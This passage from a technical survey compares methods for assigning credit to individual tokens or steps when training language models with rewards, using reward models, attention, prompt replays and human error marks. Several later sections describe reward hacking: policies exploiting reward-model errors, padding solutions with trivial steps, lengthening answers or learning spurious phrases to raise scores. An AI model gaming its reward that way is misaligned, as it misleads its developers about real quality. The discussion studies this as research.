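| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Answers from an assistant | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

Language-model judges preferred SCAR's summaries to those from ordinary training 61 percent of the time, and its assistant's answers 56 percent of the time. Dividing the score uniformly lowered the assistant's reward in SCAR's experiments but raised it in those by Chan and colleagues, even though both used Chan and colleagues' code for this task. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because one averages over training and the other measures the final model. Still, spreading the reward out evidently does not always help.

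The many extra calls to the reward model take computing time. On summaries, SCAR achieved less reward per hour of computing time than ABC when each part was a single token. With longer spans, it achieved more than any of the other methods, though this comparison used only one run of each method.

### Gradients of the reward model

A much cheaper way to estimate a token's influence is to ask how the score would respond to a small change in that token. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, start from a flip test in which a padding token, a filler that carries no content, replaces one token of the output. Running this test on every token would need a separate pass for each. They approximate all the results with one forward and one backward pass:

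$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R^{\top}(e_i - e_{\varnothing}),$$

where $e_i$ is the vector that represents token $i$ in the reward model and $e_{\varnothing}$ is the vector for the padding token. The gradient gives the slope of the score at the original text, and the formula assumes that this slope stays the same all the way to the replacement. Where the score levels off, the estimate can be far too small.

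Their method, P2T, applies this to a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. If the step has score $R_s$, token $i$ in it receives

$$R_s + \eta\, \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}\, R_s,$$

with $\eta = 0.5$ by default. P2T adds this number to the token's GRPO advantage. Every token gets the full step score before the division begins, so a longer step receives more in total, and nothing ties the sum to the original reward. P2T therefore fails the condition:

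| Method | Source of the shares | Sum over one output | Keeps the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RED | Changes in the prefix score | Final score minus the prompt's score | Yes |
| ABC | Attention weights | Final score | Yes |
| SCAR | Approximate Shapley values | Final score | Yes |
| P2T | Gradients of the step score | Depends on the length of the steps | No |

With a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, P2T nonetheless raised average accuracy on seven test sets to 53.8 percent, from 48.0 percent with GRPO. Giving every token its step's score, without dividing it inside the step, reached 50.6 percent, so the gradient shares added 3.2 points. That gain is surprisingly large, because in a step of 100 equally influential tokens the division raises each token's step reward by only half a percent. The ablation includes a single accuracy for each variant, with no spread over training runs, so the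 exact contribution of each part is uncertain.

The formula also discards the sign of a token's influence. In a step with a positive score, a token that lowered the score gets extra reward if its influence was large. Wu and colleagues tried a version that keeps the sign, but its accuracy was lower, at 52.6 percent. They suggest that the positive and negative shares within a step do not balance. Using the end-of-response token as the replacement, instead of the padding token, reduced accuracy to 50.3 percent, slightly below the result without gradient shares.

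### Outputs with several checks

When a program can check several parts of an output separately, it gives training more information than a single final score does. For example, one check might give the booking record a point for the right city, and another might give it a point for the right date. GRPO usually adds such rewards together before computing an advantage, which discards the information about which parts were right.

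In a group of four records, two are correct, one has Lisbon and 5 March, and one has Porto and 3 May. Their total rewards are 2, 2, 1 and 1. Using the sample standard deviation, GRPO gives every token of the record with Lisbon and 5 March an advantage of −0.87, so the correct city, Lisbon, becomes less likely along with the wrong date.

If we standardise the two rewards separately, the same record has an advantage of 0.5 for the city and −1.5 for the date. GDPO, another 2026 method, does this but then adds the results, so every token gets an advantage of −1 and the tokens for Lisbon are still penalised for the date. *AnchorCredit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls this cross-component credit misassignment. A component is a part of the output with its own check.

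This is simple to fix for the fields themselves by giving the city's tokens 0.5 and the date's tokens −1.5. But models often write out their reasoning before the record, and no check shows which of those sentences led to which field.

### Tracing a value back to its reasoning

AnchorCredit uses the policy's own attention to connect each field to the earlier sentences. It measures how much the tokens of the field's finished value attend to each sentence, averaged over layers and attention heads. It then rescales these numbers so that each sentence's weights over all the fields sum to 1.

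Suppose the policy writes, "The hotel should be in Lisbon. The customer wrote 3/5, which means 5 March." The first sentence has a weight of 0.8 for the city and 0.2 for the date, so it gets the city's advantage of 0.5. The second sentence has the reverse weights, so it gets the date's advantage of −1.5. The policy then learns to avoid misreading the date without becoming less likely to write the sentence about Lisbon.

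A sentence with nearly equal weights for every field may contribute to the whole record. AnchorCredit therefore sorts the weights and finds the largest gap between neighbours. With $K$ fields, it assigns the sentence to particular fields only if this gap is at least $0.5/K$, which is 0.25 for two fields. Otherwise the sentence keeps the advantage of the whole output. If several fields lie above the gap, the sentence gets the average of their advantages. If those advantages differ in sign, it gets the advantage of the field with the largest weight instead. Finally, AnchorCredit standardises the advantages across all tokens and limits them to between −3 and 3.

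Li, Xie and colleagues built a dataset of 7,200 products from the online shop AliExpress. The model reads a product's pictures and description and predicts its packaged weight, its dimensions and whether it can be folded. For weight and dimensions, the table gives the total absolute error as a percentage of the total true value. For foldability, it gives the F1 score, which is higher when there are fewer missed cases and false alarms.

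| Method | Weight error | Dimension error | Foldability F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.9 | 22.5 | 89.6 |
| GDPO | 26.2 | 20.5 | 88.3 |
| Separate credit for output values only | 30.8 | 21.9 | 89.4 |
| Separate credit for reasoning only | 25.3 | 19.9 | 92.5 |
| AnchorCredit | 25.1 | 19.7 | 91.3 |

Separate credit for the output values barely improved on GRPO, while separate credit for the reasoning produced nearly all of the gain. That makes sense if the model settles on its answer while reasoning, before it fills in the record. GDPO, which doesn't trace anything, got about four-fifths of the improvement in weight, so much of the benefit on this dataset comes from standardising the rewards separately. On a second task, estimating the fat, carbohydrate and protein in photographed meals, GDPO did worse than GRPO, with an average error of 38.7 percent compared with 35.0 for GRPO and 33.1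 for AnchorCredit.

These figures come from one training run per method. Over three runs, the method reduced weight error by 2.3 points rather than 5.7, and dimension error by 1.1 rather than 2.8. In a text-only task where the model keeps track of a user's requests during a conversation, the method also raised the share of cases with every detail right from 75.3 to 81.3 percent. Reading out the attention took about 13 percent of the training time.

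The researchers tested the links between sentences and fields by comparing them with labels from another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra. On answers from the untrained model, AnchorCredit's links had an F1 score of 76.5, compared with 61.1 for keyword matching and 38.1 for a gradient-based method. This is good evidence that attention finds which field a sentence is about, but showing that the sentence determined the field's value would require changing the sentence and generating the record again.

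AnchorCredit does not guarantee that the goal stays the same, and the paper acknowledges that the method changes the training objective. The sum condition applies to rewards that an algorithm adds up over time, but AnchorCredit assigns an advantage directly to each token.

### Replaying the output without one checker's information

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds the relevant tokens by changing the prompt. Its method, MRTPO, writes down the information behind each check, such as the required format, a database error message or the correct query. It then feeds the finished output back to the policy twice, once with all this information in the prompt and once with one check's information left out. It compares the two sets of next-token probabilities at every position, and a large difference marks that position as relevant to the check.

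The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical probabilities and, after scaling, 1 for probabilities with nothing in common. With $q_{k,t}$ as the distance for check $k$ at token $t$, and $\bar q_k$ as its average over the output, the token's weight is

$$w_{k,t} = (1-\beta) + \beta\,\frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k}.$$

MRTPO multiplies each check's advantage by these weights and adds the results. The weights average 1, so each output gets the same total credit as under GDPO.

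In the record with Lisbon and 5 March, suppose the information about the city changes only the prediction of the city, and likewise for the date. With $\beta = 1/2$, each check gives its own field a weight of 2 and the other two fields a weight of 1/2. The city's credit is $0.5 \times 2 - 1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The date gets −2.75 and the comment −0.5. All three had −1 under GDPO, and their average is still −1. Lisbon becomes more likely, but the comment's credit is still negative because every token gets part of every check's advantage.

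Keeping an output's total credit the same is different from keeping the sum of its rewards the same. If a token's weight depends only on the text before it, the weight changes how fast the policy learns at that token but not in which direction. MRTPO's weights mostly meet this condition because they compare predictions made before the token appears. However, they also use information about the finished output, such as its error message, and an average over the whole output, which can introduce some bias.

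Zhai and colleagues tested MRTPO on writing database queries in SQL, with separate checks for the format, for whether the query runs and for whether it returns the right result. In one example, a query reads from a table called "telefone", which does not exist. The replay places most of the penalty on that name and on the selected columns, while the credit for correct formatting goes to the tags around the answer. They also tested prompts with five to thirteen constraints, such as rules about length or wording, and checked each constraint separately. The table shows average accuracy over several test sets:

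| Task and model | GRPO | GDPO | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL, 3B model | 65.4% | 67.3% | 68.6% |
| SQL, 7B model | 70.9% | 71.6% | 73.2% |
| Constraints, Qwen3-4B | 61.1% | 61.4% | 62.5% |
| Constraints, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5% | 56.7% | 57.4% |

MRTPO's gains over GDPO are between 0.7 and 1.6 points. The clearest gain is for the 7B model on SQL, where results varied by only 0.2 to 0.3 points between runs. For the 3B model and for Qwen2.5-7B, the gain is smaller than GDPO's variation between runs. MRTPO also did worse than GDPO on some test sets, including one of the six SQL sets with the 3B model. On a third task, calling software tools, MRTPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's overall accuracy from 79.3 to 80.1 percent on one group of tests and from 67.1 to 68.7 percent on another.

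The replay generates no new text. It takes one pass for the full prompt and one for each check, so a prompt with 13 constraints takes up to 14 passes per output. The result also depends on how well the policy uses the information. If the policy cannot relate the correct query to the one it wrote, its predictions will hardly change at the mistake, and the penalty will stay spread out.

### Errors in the scorer

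All these methods try to divide a score among the parts, so an error in the score becomes an error in the shares. For example, the MRTPO paper shows a query that uses "at least 30" where it should use "more than 30". If no entry in the test database were exactly 30, the query would return the right result and be rewarded despite the mistake.

Reward models leave more room for such errors. P2T's accuracy ranged from 50.0 to 53.8 percent across three process reward models, a difference nearly as large as its improvement over GRPO. In one of RED's experiments, a model trained to be both helpful and harmless became more helpful according to its reward model, but the share of safe answers fell from 44 to 37 percent. Chan and colleagues warn that better optimisation could make a policy overfit to the reward model, although they saw no sign that ABC made this worse.

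Even a perfect division of the score would not correct a reward model that had learned to score the wrong thing. Suppose people compared booking replies and preferred the ones with the right date. If those replies also ended in "Many thanks" more often, the reward model might learn to score the phrase. RED, SCAR or a gradient would then correctly credit the phrase for its part in the score, and the policy would learn to write it faster. Nobody could tell from the shares that the people had cared only about the date.

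## Asking people which parts are wrong

A person who marks the date in a booking reply as wrong provides information that dividing up the final score cannot. But marking takes time, people may mark different parts of the same reply, and a model trained on the marks may be no better than one trained on overall scores. Researchers have studied these problems in translation, long answers and mathematical reasoning.

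### Simulated marks in translation

A mark can enter training as a weight on a token. Ordinary supervised training of a translation model raises the log-probability of every word in a correct translation. Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov (2018), in *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation*, applied the same formula to the model's own translations, but counted only the words marked as correct:

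$$L(\theta) = \sum_t w_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $w_t$ is 1 for a marked word and 0 for any other. The model still reads the wrong words as context, but it doesn't learn to repeat them.

The researchers worked at eBay, where shoppers could spot a bad translation without being able to write a better one. They knew of no dataset of human marks, so they simulated them by comparing each machine translation with a reference translation and marking the longest string of words that the two had in common. They then trained a model on its own translations of text from a new domain. The table gives BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a reference:

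| Training on the new domain | German to English | English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6 | 32.7 |
| Own translations, all words weighted equally | 31.4 | 35.6 |
| Own translations, best single weight per sentence | 31.6 | 36.2 |
| Own translations, marked words only | 32.3 | 38.8 |

Nearly half of the total gain came from training on the model's own translations without any judgement of their quality. Marks added 0.7 and 2.6 points over the best result with one weight per sentence, so knowing which words were right clearly helped in this simulation.

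The simulation favours marks, though, because it derives them from reference translations and then tests the model by comparing its output with other references. A person would also accept good wordings that the reference doesn't contain. People also make mistakes, which Petrushkov and colleagues imitated by adding errors to the marks. Leaving a quarter of the correct words unmarked made almost no difference. Putting a quarter of the marks on wrong words lowered the Spanish score from 38.8 to 37.2, and putting half of them on wrong words lowered it to 35.6, the same as with no marks. So an annotator does less harm by missing some correct words than by marking wrong words as correct.

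### Marking compared with correcting

In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) replaced the simulation with ten human annotators, eight of them students of translation or interpreting. The annotators worked on machine translations of TED talks from English into German. Each marked the wrong words in 100 sentences, corrected another 100, and chose between marking and correcting for a further 100.

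Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it, and about 20 times as many clicks and keystrokes per character. The paper's conclusion puts the saving at "several orders of magnitude", far more than these figures support.

Marks are quick to make partly because they convey less. Annotators could not show that words were in the wrong order, and they could not mark a missing word because there was nothing to click on. Several asked for a way to mark gaps. The same problem would arise if a booking record left out the customer's request for a ground-floor room.

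People also judged the translations more strictly when they corrected them. They changed more than twice as many words as they marked, and left only 0.3 percent of sentences untouched, compared with 26 percent when marking. Kreutzer and colleagues found that annotators often rewrote translations that were already adequate. Corrections therefore reflect personal preferences as well as faults, and a model trained on them will treat both as errors.

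When annotators could choose between marking errors and correcting them, they chose marking for 62 percent of the sentences. Yet six of the ten said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting, although it was slower and paid the same.

### Agreement on how much is wrong, and on where

Kreutzer and colleagues measured reliability with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

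where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The researchers measured it on a short extra set of sentences, which each annotator saw several times:

| Task | Between annotators | Same annotator, repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | 0.201 | 0.522 |
| Correcting | 0.542 | 0.820 |
| Free choice | 0.473 | 0.775 |

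To compare marks with corrections, the researchers reduced each annotated sentence to the share of its words that the annotator had marked or changed. The low value of 0.201 therefore measures agreement on that share, not on which words were wrong. Suppose one person marks only the city in a three-field booking record and another marks only the date. They agree perfectly by this measure, although they disagree about where the error is. If one person marks "March" and another marks "5 March", they have found the same mistake but disagree by this measure.

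In *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2024) measured agreement among three professional translators who marked the same software texts. On the 43 sentences that no one skipped, alpha was 0.306 for the share of words marked and 0.466 for the labels on individual words. One translator marked 25 percent of the words on average, while the other two marked 17 percent. A difference in strictness like this lowers agreement about the share even when people find the same main errors.

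The sample is small, and the two alphas are not strictly comparable, because one is for percentages and the other for yes-or-no labels. Still, people may agree more about where the errors are than 0.201 suggests. But even 0.466 means a lot of disagreement, and these were professionals told to mark only words they would delete or change.

### Positive and negative weights

Kreutzer and colleagues trained with the same weighted likelihood as in the simulation, but gave each unmarked token a weight of +0.5 and each token marked as wrong a weight of −0.5. Their training therefore makes wrong tokens less likely, whereas Petrushkov and colleagues ignored them.

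If a judge of the booking records marks Porto and 5 March as wrong wherever they occur, and never marks the comment, the push on the city's logit is $0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{4}$ when the policy writes Lisbon. When it writes Porto, the push is $-0.5 \times -\tfrac{1}{2}$, which is also $\tfrac{1}{4}$. So every record makes Lisbon more likely, whatever the date. With a final reward and a baseline, the average push was only $\tfrac{1}{8}$, and the push made a correct choice less likely in half of the records.

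Nobody marks the comment, so its weight is always +0.5, and each record pushes the policy by 1/4 towards whichever comment it contains. The variance of this push is 1/16, or 4/64, compared with 3/64 under the final reward. Marking wrong words removes the noise from the city and the date but adds some to the comment, because the formula treats unmarked words as good. Giving unmarked tokens a weight of 0 would avoid this noise, but training would then only make wrong tokens less likely, which doesn't identify the right one among many thousands of words.

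On fresh rollouts, weights of 1 and 0 would give the same average update as +0.5 and −0.5, since subtracting 0.5 from every weight is just a baseline. But Kreutzer and colleagues trained on a fixed set of translations, one for each source sentence. The training data contains no alternative translations, so it matters whether a wrong word gets a weight of 0 or −0.5. They found that the negative weight worked slightly better.

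### How much the location of the marks added

The study used about 1,000 marked and 1,000 corrected sentences to adapt a general translation model to TED talks. TER, the translation edit rate, counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, so lower is better:

| Training signal | BLEU | TER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9 | 58.6 |
| Corrections | 24.6 | 57.4 |
| One-fifth of the corrections | 24.1 | 57.9 |
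| Marks, weights 1 and 0 | 24.4 | 57.5 |
| Marks, weights +0.5 and −0.5 | 24.6 | 57.4 |
| Random marks | 24.1 | 58.1 |
| One score per sentence, from corrections | 24.6 | 57.4 |
| One score per sentence, from marks | 24.5 | 57.6 |

Marks worked as well as corrections by these two measures. They worked better for the same human effort, because annotators can mark about five times as many sentences as they can correct in the same time.

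The last row suggests that the location of the marks contributed little to this success. For that row, the researchers ignored which words were marked and gave every token in a sentence the same weight, computed from the share of words marked. The BLEU score fell by only 0.1, one-seventh of the gain over the original model.

Human marks beat random marks by 0.5 points, but the gap may not be due only to where the marks were placed. Each word had a 0.5 probability of being marked at random, whereas people marked less than half of the words. If both used weights of +0.5 and −0.5, the random weights averaged zero and the human weights averaged above zero, so training on human marks also strengthened the model's existing translations more. The simulation had already shown that this alone can raise BLEU considerably. A fairer control would have kept the number of marks in each sentence but placed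 them on random words.

The table also has no row for training on all the translations with equal weights, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from human judgement of any kind. The sentence scores don't settle this, because they are never negative and so also train the model to repeat its own translations. The paper defines each sentence's score as the share of words marked. If that means marked as wrong, the worst translations would have the largest weights, so the authors probably meant the share of correct words.

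Marking where the errors were might have added little here because a sentence is short enough that a single score for it is already fairly precise, and there were only 1,000 sentences. Marks might matter much more in a 500-word answer, where one overall score covers many separate claims.

Marking could also be a useful way to produce the overall score. Petrushkov and colleagues suspected that people are more likely to judge by a common standard when they mark words than when they answer an open question about quality. They cite earlier work at the company in which users' star ratings were too noisy to improve translations. Kreutzer and colleagues did not ask their annotators for ordinary ratings, so we can't tell from their study whether a count of marked words is a better score than a rating.

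Three bilingual raters also compared the new translations with those of the original model. Excluding identical translations, they preferred the model trained on marks in 43 percent of cases and the original in 36 percent. They preferred the model trained on corrections in 49 percent of cases and the original in 35 percent. The raters did not see translations from the models trained on random marks or sentence scores, so the evidence about whether the location of the marks matters comes only from automatic measures.

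### Later work on translation marks

The 2020 study used a recurrent network, a type of model that transformers have since largely replaced. In *Enhancing Supervised Learning with Contrastive Markings in Neural Machine Translation Training*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2023) tried the same weights with a transformer and far more data. They went back to automatic marks, made by comparing the model's translations with references or with professional translators' corrections. Half of the training objective came from the marks and half from ordinary training on the correct text.

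This lowered TER from 48.2 to 47.8 on TED talks and from 31.3 to 30.7 on Wikipedia articles. In early experiments with a fixed set of marked translations, results improved at first and then got worse. Marks go out of date as the policy changes, just as estimates of advantage do. Translating everything again and computing new marks after each pass through the data avoided the decline. A program can easily do that for the 159,000 sentences of TED talks in the training set, but people can't.

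In their 2024 study, Berger and colleagues instead put the marks in the prompt and asked a language model to correct its translation. They showed it five similar examples, each with marks and a corrected version. Llama 13B, an open model from Meta, changed only 7 percent of the words marked as wrong when it had to find the errors itself, and 15 percent when the marks were in the prompt. The researchers also checked by hand the 100 sentences with the most changes, and the share with correct changes rose from 32 to 67 percent. BLEU rose by only 0.3 points.

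The larger GPT-3.5 changed 77 percent of the marked words without seeing the marks and 78 percent with them, so the marks helped it little in finding the words to change. With the marks, it did leave more of the unmarked words alone. Both models date from 2023, and the marks might help a stronger model even less. In this use, the model can use a mark's location directly to choose which word to change, without having to learn anything lasting from it.

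### Marks by type of error in long answers

Long answers can fail in several ways at once, and one overall rating combines them all. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked whether people could give more useful feedback by marking each error and naming its type. The task was to answer ambiguous factual questions from a set of passages, typically in a few sentences.

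Workers looked for three types of error:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, which the researchers assessed for each sub-sentence, a part of a sentence between commas or semicolons
- facts that were wrong or that the passages did not support, assessed for each sentence
- missing information, assessed for the answer as a whole

The workers also rewrote each answer to fix its errors. For comparison, the same group ranked pairs of answers by overall quality, as in ordinary RLHF.

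The marks did not train the policy directly. The researchers first trained one reward model for each type of error, and these could then score new answers as the policy changed. This avoids the problem of marks going out of date, at least as long as the new answers resemble the ones that people marked. The reward for the token at step $t$ was

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \sum_{j} w_k\, R_k(x,y,j)\,[t = T_j^k] \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

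$R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score from reward model $k$ for segment $j$, and $w_k$ is the weight for that model's error type. The bracket is 1 at the segment's last token, $T_j^k$, and 0 elsewhere. The final term penalises the policy for drifting from its initial model. Before weighting, the relevance model scored each sub-sentence +1 if it detected no error and −1 if it detected one. PPO then trained the policy on these rewards.

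### Agreement and cost for long answers

Two workers marked the same 300 examples. They rarely chose exactly the same span for an error, but they agreed in 83 percent of cases on whether a sub-sentence contained irrelevant text, in 92 percent on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and in 85 percent on whether an answer was complete. After seeing this, the researchers chose these coarser units for their reward models instead of exact spans.

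These percentages include agreement by chance. Workers called 75 percent of answers incomplete, so two people who guessed at that rate would agree 62.5 percent of the time. The corrected agreement is

$$\frac{0.85 - 0.625}{1 - 0.625} = 0.6.$$

If the 300 examples had the same error rates as the training data, the same correction would give about 0.66 for relevance and 0.8 for facts. With two workers and many examples, these figures are nearly the same as Krippendorff's alpha, so agreement was probably much higher than in the translation studies. Using larger units and selecting workers both help. The researchers accepted 15 of the roughly 70 people whose qualifying tasks they reviewed. Each worker could also consult a good human answer while marking.

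Marking took about six minutes per question, the same as giving preferences. But a worker who gave preferences compared four answers in six pairs, while a worker who marked errors read, marked and rewrote a single answer. Detailed feedback therefore need not take more time overall, but marking may still be slower than giving preferences when both cover the same text.

The reward models learned from this feedback with mixed success. The relevance model was right about 69.6 percent of sub-sentences and the factual model about 77.8 percent of sentences. However, about 68 percent of the labelled training sentences had no factual error, so a model that never reported one would do nearly as well as the factual model on similar data. The completeness model picked the better of two answers 70.9 percent of the time. The reward model trained on overall preferences was right on only 57.2 percent of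 its own pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent.

### Location and category

After training, the reward models gave the following average scores to answers from the test set:

| Training | Relevant sub-sentences | Factually correct sentences | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.05 |
| Overall preferences | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.10 |
| Marks by error type | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |

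The policy trained on marks had an advantage here because it had trained on these same scores. But people also found fewer errors of fact and relevance in its answers than in those of the policy trained on preferences. On completeness, they preferred its answers in 19.5 percent of 200 comparisons and the other policy's in 9.5 percent.

The difference was smaller when people compared overall quality. They rated the answers from the policy trained on marks better in 30.5 percent of comparisons (61), worse in 24.5 percent (49), and tied in the rest. A fair coin flipped 110 times would give a split at least this uneven about three times in ten. Detailed feedback improved the qualities it described, but the evidence that people preferred the answers overall is weak.

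It is also unclear how much the location of the marks contributed. Unlike the policy trained on preferences, the policy trained on marks had rewards at several points in the answer, separate rewards for three types of error, and a completeness model built from the workers' rewritten answers. The completeness result suggests that separating the types of error can help even without location information, because the completeness reward covered the whole answer and arrived only at the end. One could isolate the effect of location by adding up the scores from the same three reward models and giving the total at the last token.

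Separate types also let a developer change the weight of each one, a benefit that doesn't depend on location. As the relevance weight fell from 0.4 to 0.3 to 0.2, the average answer length rose from 75 to 99 to 110. The longer answers were more complete and more factual, but less relevant.

The reward formula helps explain these lengths. The sum of the rewards isn't tied to one overall judgement, so the policy can increase it by writing more. If the factual reward is also +1 or −1, a true but irrelevant sentence with only one sub-sentence adds $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$ to the total at the standard weights, even though workers would mark it as an error. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, the answers became about three-quarters longer, and the policy copied large amounts of text from the passages.

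One experiment in the paper isolates the timing of the reward, but it involves no human marks. The researchers trained GPT-2, an older language model, to write less toxic text, using the Perspective classifier to score toxicity. One version received the score at the end. The other received a reward for each sentence, equal to the change in the score that sentence caused, just as RED divides a reward model's score among tokens. The toxicity of the worst of four outputs per prompt fell, on average, from 0.192 to 0.130 with the final reward and to 0.081 with a reward for each sentence.

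This is good evidence that early rewards can help PPO. But the locations came from the same classifier that measured the outcome, so they matched the goal exactly, and human marks might not. The researchers also tuned each version separately, and the version with sentence rewards ended up with a smaller penalty for drift.

### Labels for the steps of a solution

Faults are clearer in a mathematical solution than in an essay or a translation, and the solution's steps are natural units to mark. In the largest study of this kind, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH. A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions.

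The researchers compared two ways of training a reward model. Outcome supervision uses a single label for whether the whole solution is right, while process supervision uses a label for whether each step is right.

Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and reasonable and made progress towards the solution. A step that was correct and easy to check but made no progress was neutral, and anything else was negative. Labellers could see the correct final answer but no worked solution, so that they would not favour one route to it.

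The researchers admitted only labellers who agreed with them on at least 75 percent of 30 test questions, and kept checking their work with further test questions. This figure measures how often labellers agreed with the researchers, not with each other, and the screening guarantees some of that agreement.

The researchers chose solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that reached a wrong final answer, because labels on solutions with obvious errors would have been less useful. In the main phase of labelling, 13 percent of the solutions had a correct final answer, although 74 percent of the labelled steps were correct. A smaller experiment suggested that labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on solutions chosen at random.

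### Why labelling stopped at the first error

In the main phase, a labeller stopped at the first negative step. For a booking record with Porto and 5 March, they would mark Porto as wrong and leave the date unlabelled. The date could still be right, unlike in the automatic methods that count everything after the first error as wrong.

Lightman and colleagues stopped labeling at the first mistake partly to make the comparison with outcome supervision simpler. Under both kinds of supervision, a label of "correct" means that every step is right, and a label of "wrong" means that the solution contains a mistake. Process supervision adds only the position of the first mistake. Stopping there also kept the amount of human work similar, assuming that outcome supervision would rely on human judgment too. Without a known final answer, a person can establish that a solution is wrong only by finding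 a mistake in it, and by then they have already done the work needed to label the first one.

Marking the first error in a solution can provide much more information than a verdict of right or wrong, which carries at most one bit. In a solution with 20 steps, the first error can be in any of 20 places or nowhere, so its position can carry up to $\log_2 21 \approx 4.4$ bits. The difference is greater on hard problems, because nearly every attempt fails and a verdict of "wrong" therefore carries little information. Lightman and colleagues argue that this makes credit assignment hard for a reward model trained with outcome supervision, which has to infer where each failed solution went wrong.

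If labelers stop at the first error, the reward model gets almost no training labels for later steps, so its scores for them are unreliable. This hardly matters for judging a complete solution, because one bad step is enough to reject it. But it matters if the scores are later used to train a policy, because a policy that makes an early mistake and then reasons well would need reliable scores for the later steps too.

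### Process supervision compared with outcome supervision

The process reward model, or PRM, estimates the probability $p_k$ that each step $k$ is correct. The score for a whole solution is the probability that all its steps are correct, computed as

$$\text{score}(x,y) = \prod_k p_k.$$

To test the process reward model, the researchers sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, took the solution it scored highest for each problem, and checked the final answer. That answer was correct for 78.2 percent of the problems. According to the conference version by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), an outcome reward model reached 72.4 percent, and taking the most common final answer reached 69.6 percent.

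On 234 newer questions from school examinations and mathematics competitions, the process model scored 72.9 percent and the outcome model 63.8 percent. Both models had trained on mathematics, so this suggests the process model's advantage was not limited to the MATH problems.

These comparisons don't isolate the value of step labels, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The outcome model was trained on about ten times as many, and a program labelled them by checking the final answer, which also accepts solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

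A second experiment removed both differences. The researchers trained smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions, labelled by the large process reward model. For process supervision, the large model labelled the steps up to the first error. For outcome supervision, it labelled a solution correct only if it found no error in any step. Both sets of labels therefore came from the same judgements, but only the process labels showed where the error was. Process supervision gave better results at every dataset size.

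This is the clearest evidence so far that location helps, in contrast with the tiny effect in the translation study. The difference could be because a solution is longer than a sentence and one wrong step usually ruins it, while a translation with one wrong word is still mostly right. The labels in the second experiment also came from a model, which is more consistent than a group of people, so the gain from location might have been smaller with human labels.

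However, Lightman and colleagues did not use their reward models to train a policy. To do well in their test, a reward model only has to give a high score to one good solution among many. During reinforcement learning, the policy changes to increase its score, so it may find solutions that the reward model scores incorrectly.

In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues found that process and outcome supervision reached similar final accuracy on easier grade-school problems, though process supervision needed less data. Lightman and colleagues attributed the difference between those results and their own to the amount of supervision. In their experiments, too, a small amount of process supervision worked about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and process supervision was clearly better only with more step labels.

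### From human labels to sampled completions

Few people can check advanced mathematics line by line, and later researchers looked for cheaper labels. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) cites the difficulty of obtaining step labels as a reason to automate them. Math-Shepherd labels each step by sampling completions from that point, as VinePPO does. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) uses eight completions per step in its version of the method and notes that this amounts to training a value model.

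Human labellers for PRM800K judged whether a step was correct and reasonable, so a negative label marks a fault. A sampled label instead estimates how often a particular policy succeeds from that step. In a record with Porto and 3 May, the correct date would get a sampled label of 0 because every completion would fail. A false step can also get a high sampled label if the policy usually corrects it later.

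Researchers now use the name "process reward model" for both. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) lists the difficulty of defining a process reward among the approach's weaknesses, and reports that some researchers want it to measure progress or advantage instead. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) points out that researchers can train a reward model for steps without collecting step labels.

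Even correct labels for every step would not give the advantage needed to train a policy, because someone looking for faults would approve both Lisbon and the comment, whatever their advantages. Zhang treats process reward model scores as stand-ins for credit unless someone has checked them against what happens when the policy continues from a step or takes a different one.

*VeriGate*, from 2026, warns that a policy trained directly on a process reward model's scores may learn to exploit the model's systematic errors, raising its reward without improving its reasoning. It therefore argues against relying on such a model as the main source of reward.

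Even an accurate reward model might encourage a policy to pad its solutions with steps that achieve little. In an early phase of labelling for PRM800K, labellers judged several candidate steps at each point, and the solution continued from a random positive step, or from a neutral one if none was positive. This often led to long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made hardly any progress. Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as correct when they scored solutions. If a policy earned a point for every correct step, it could collect ten more points by adding ten trivial lines.

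Multiplying the probabilities avoids that reward for padding but slightly penalises length. If the reward model gave each of the ten extra lines a 99 percent chance of being correct, the solution's score would fall by almost 10 percent. That would discourage a policy from writing trivial lines, but equally from writing out ten useful steps that it could have skipped.

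## Asking people what they liked, when it went well, or what to change

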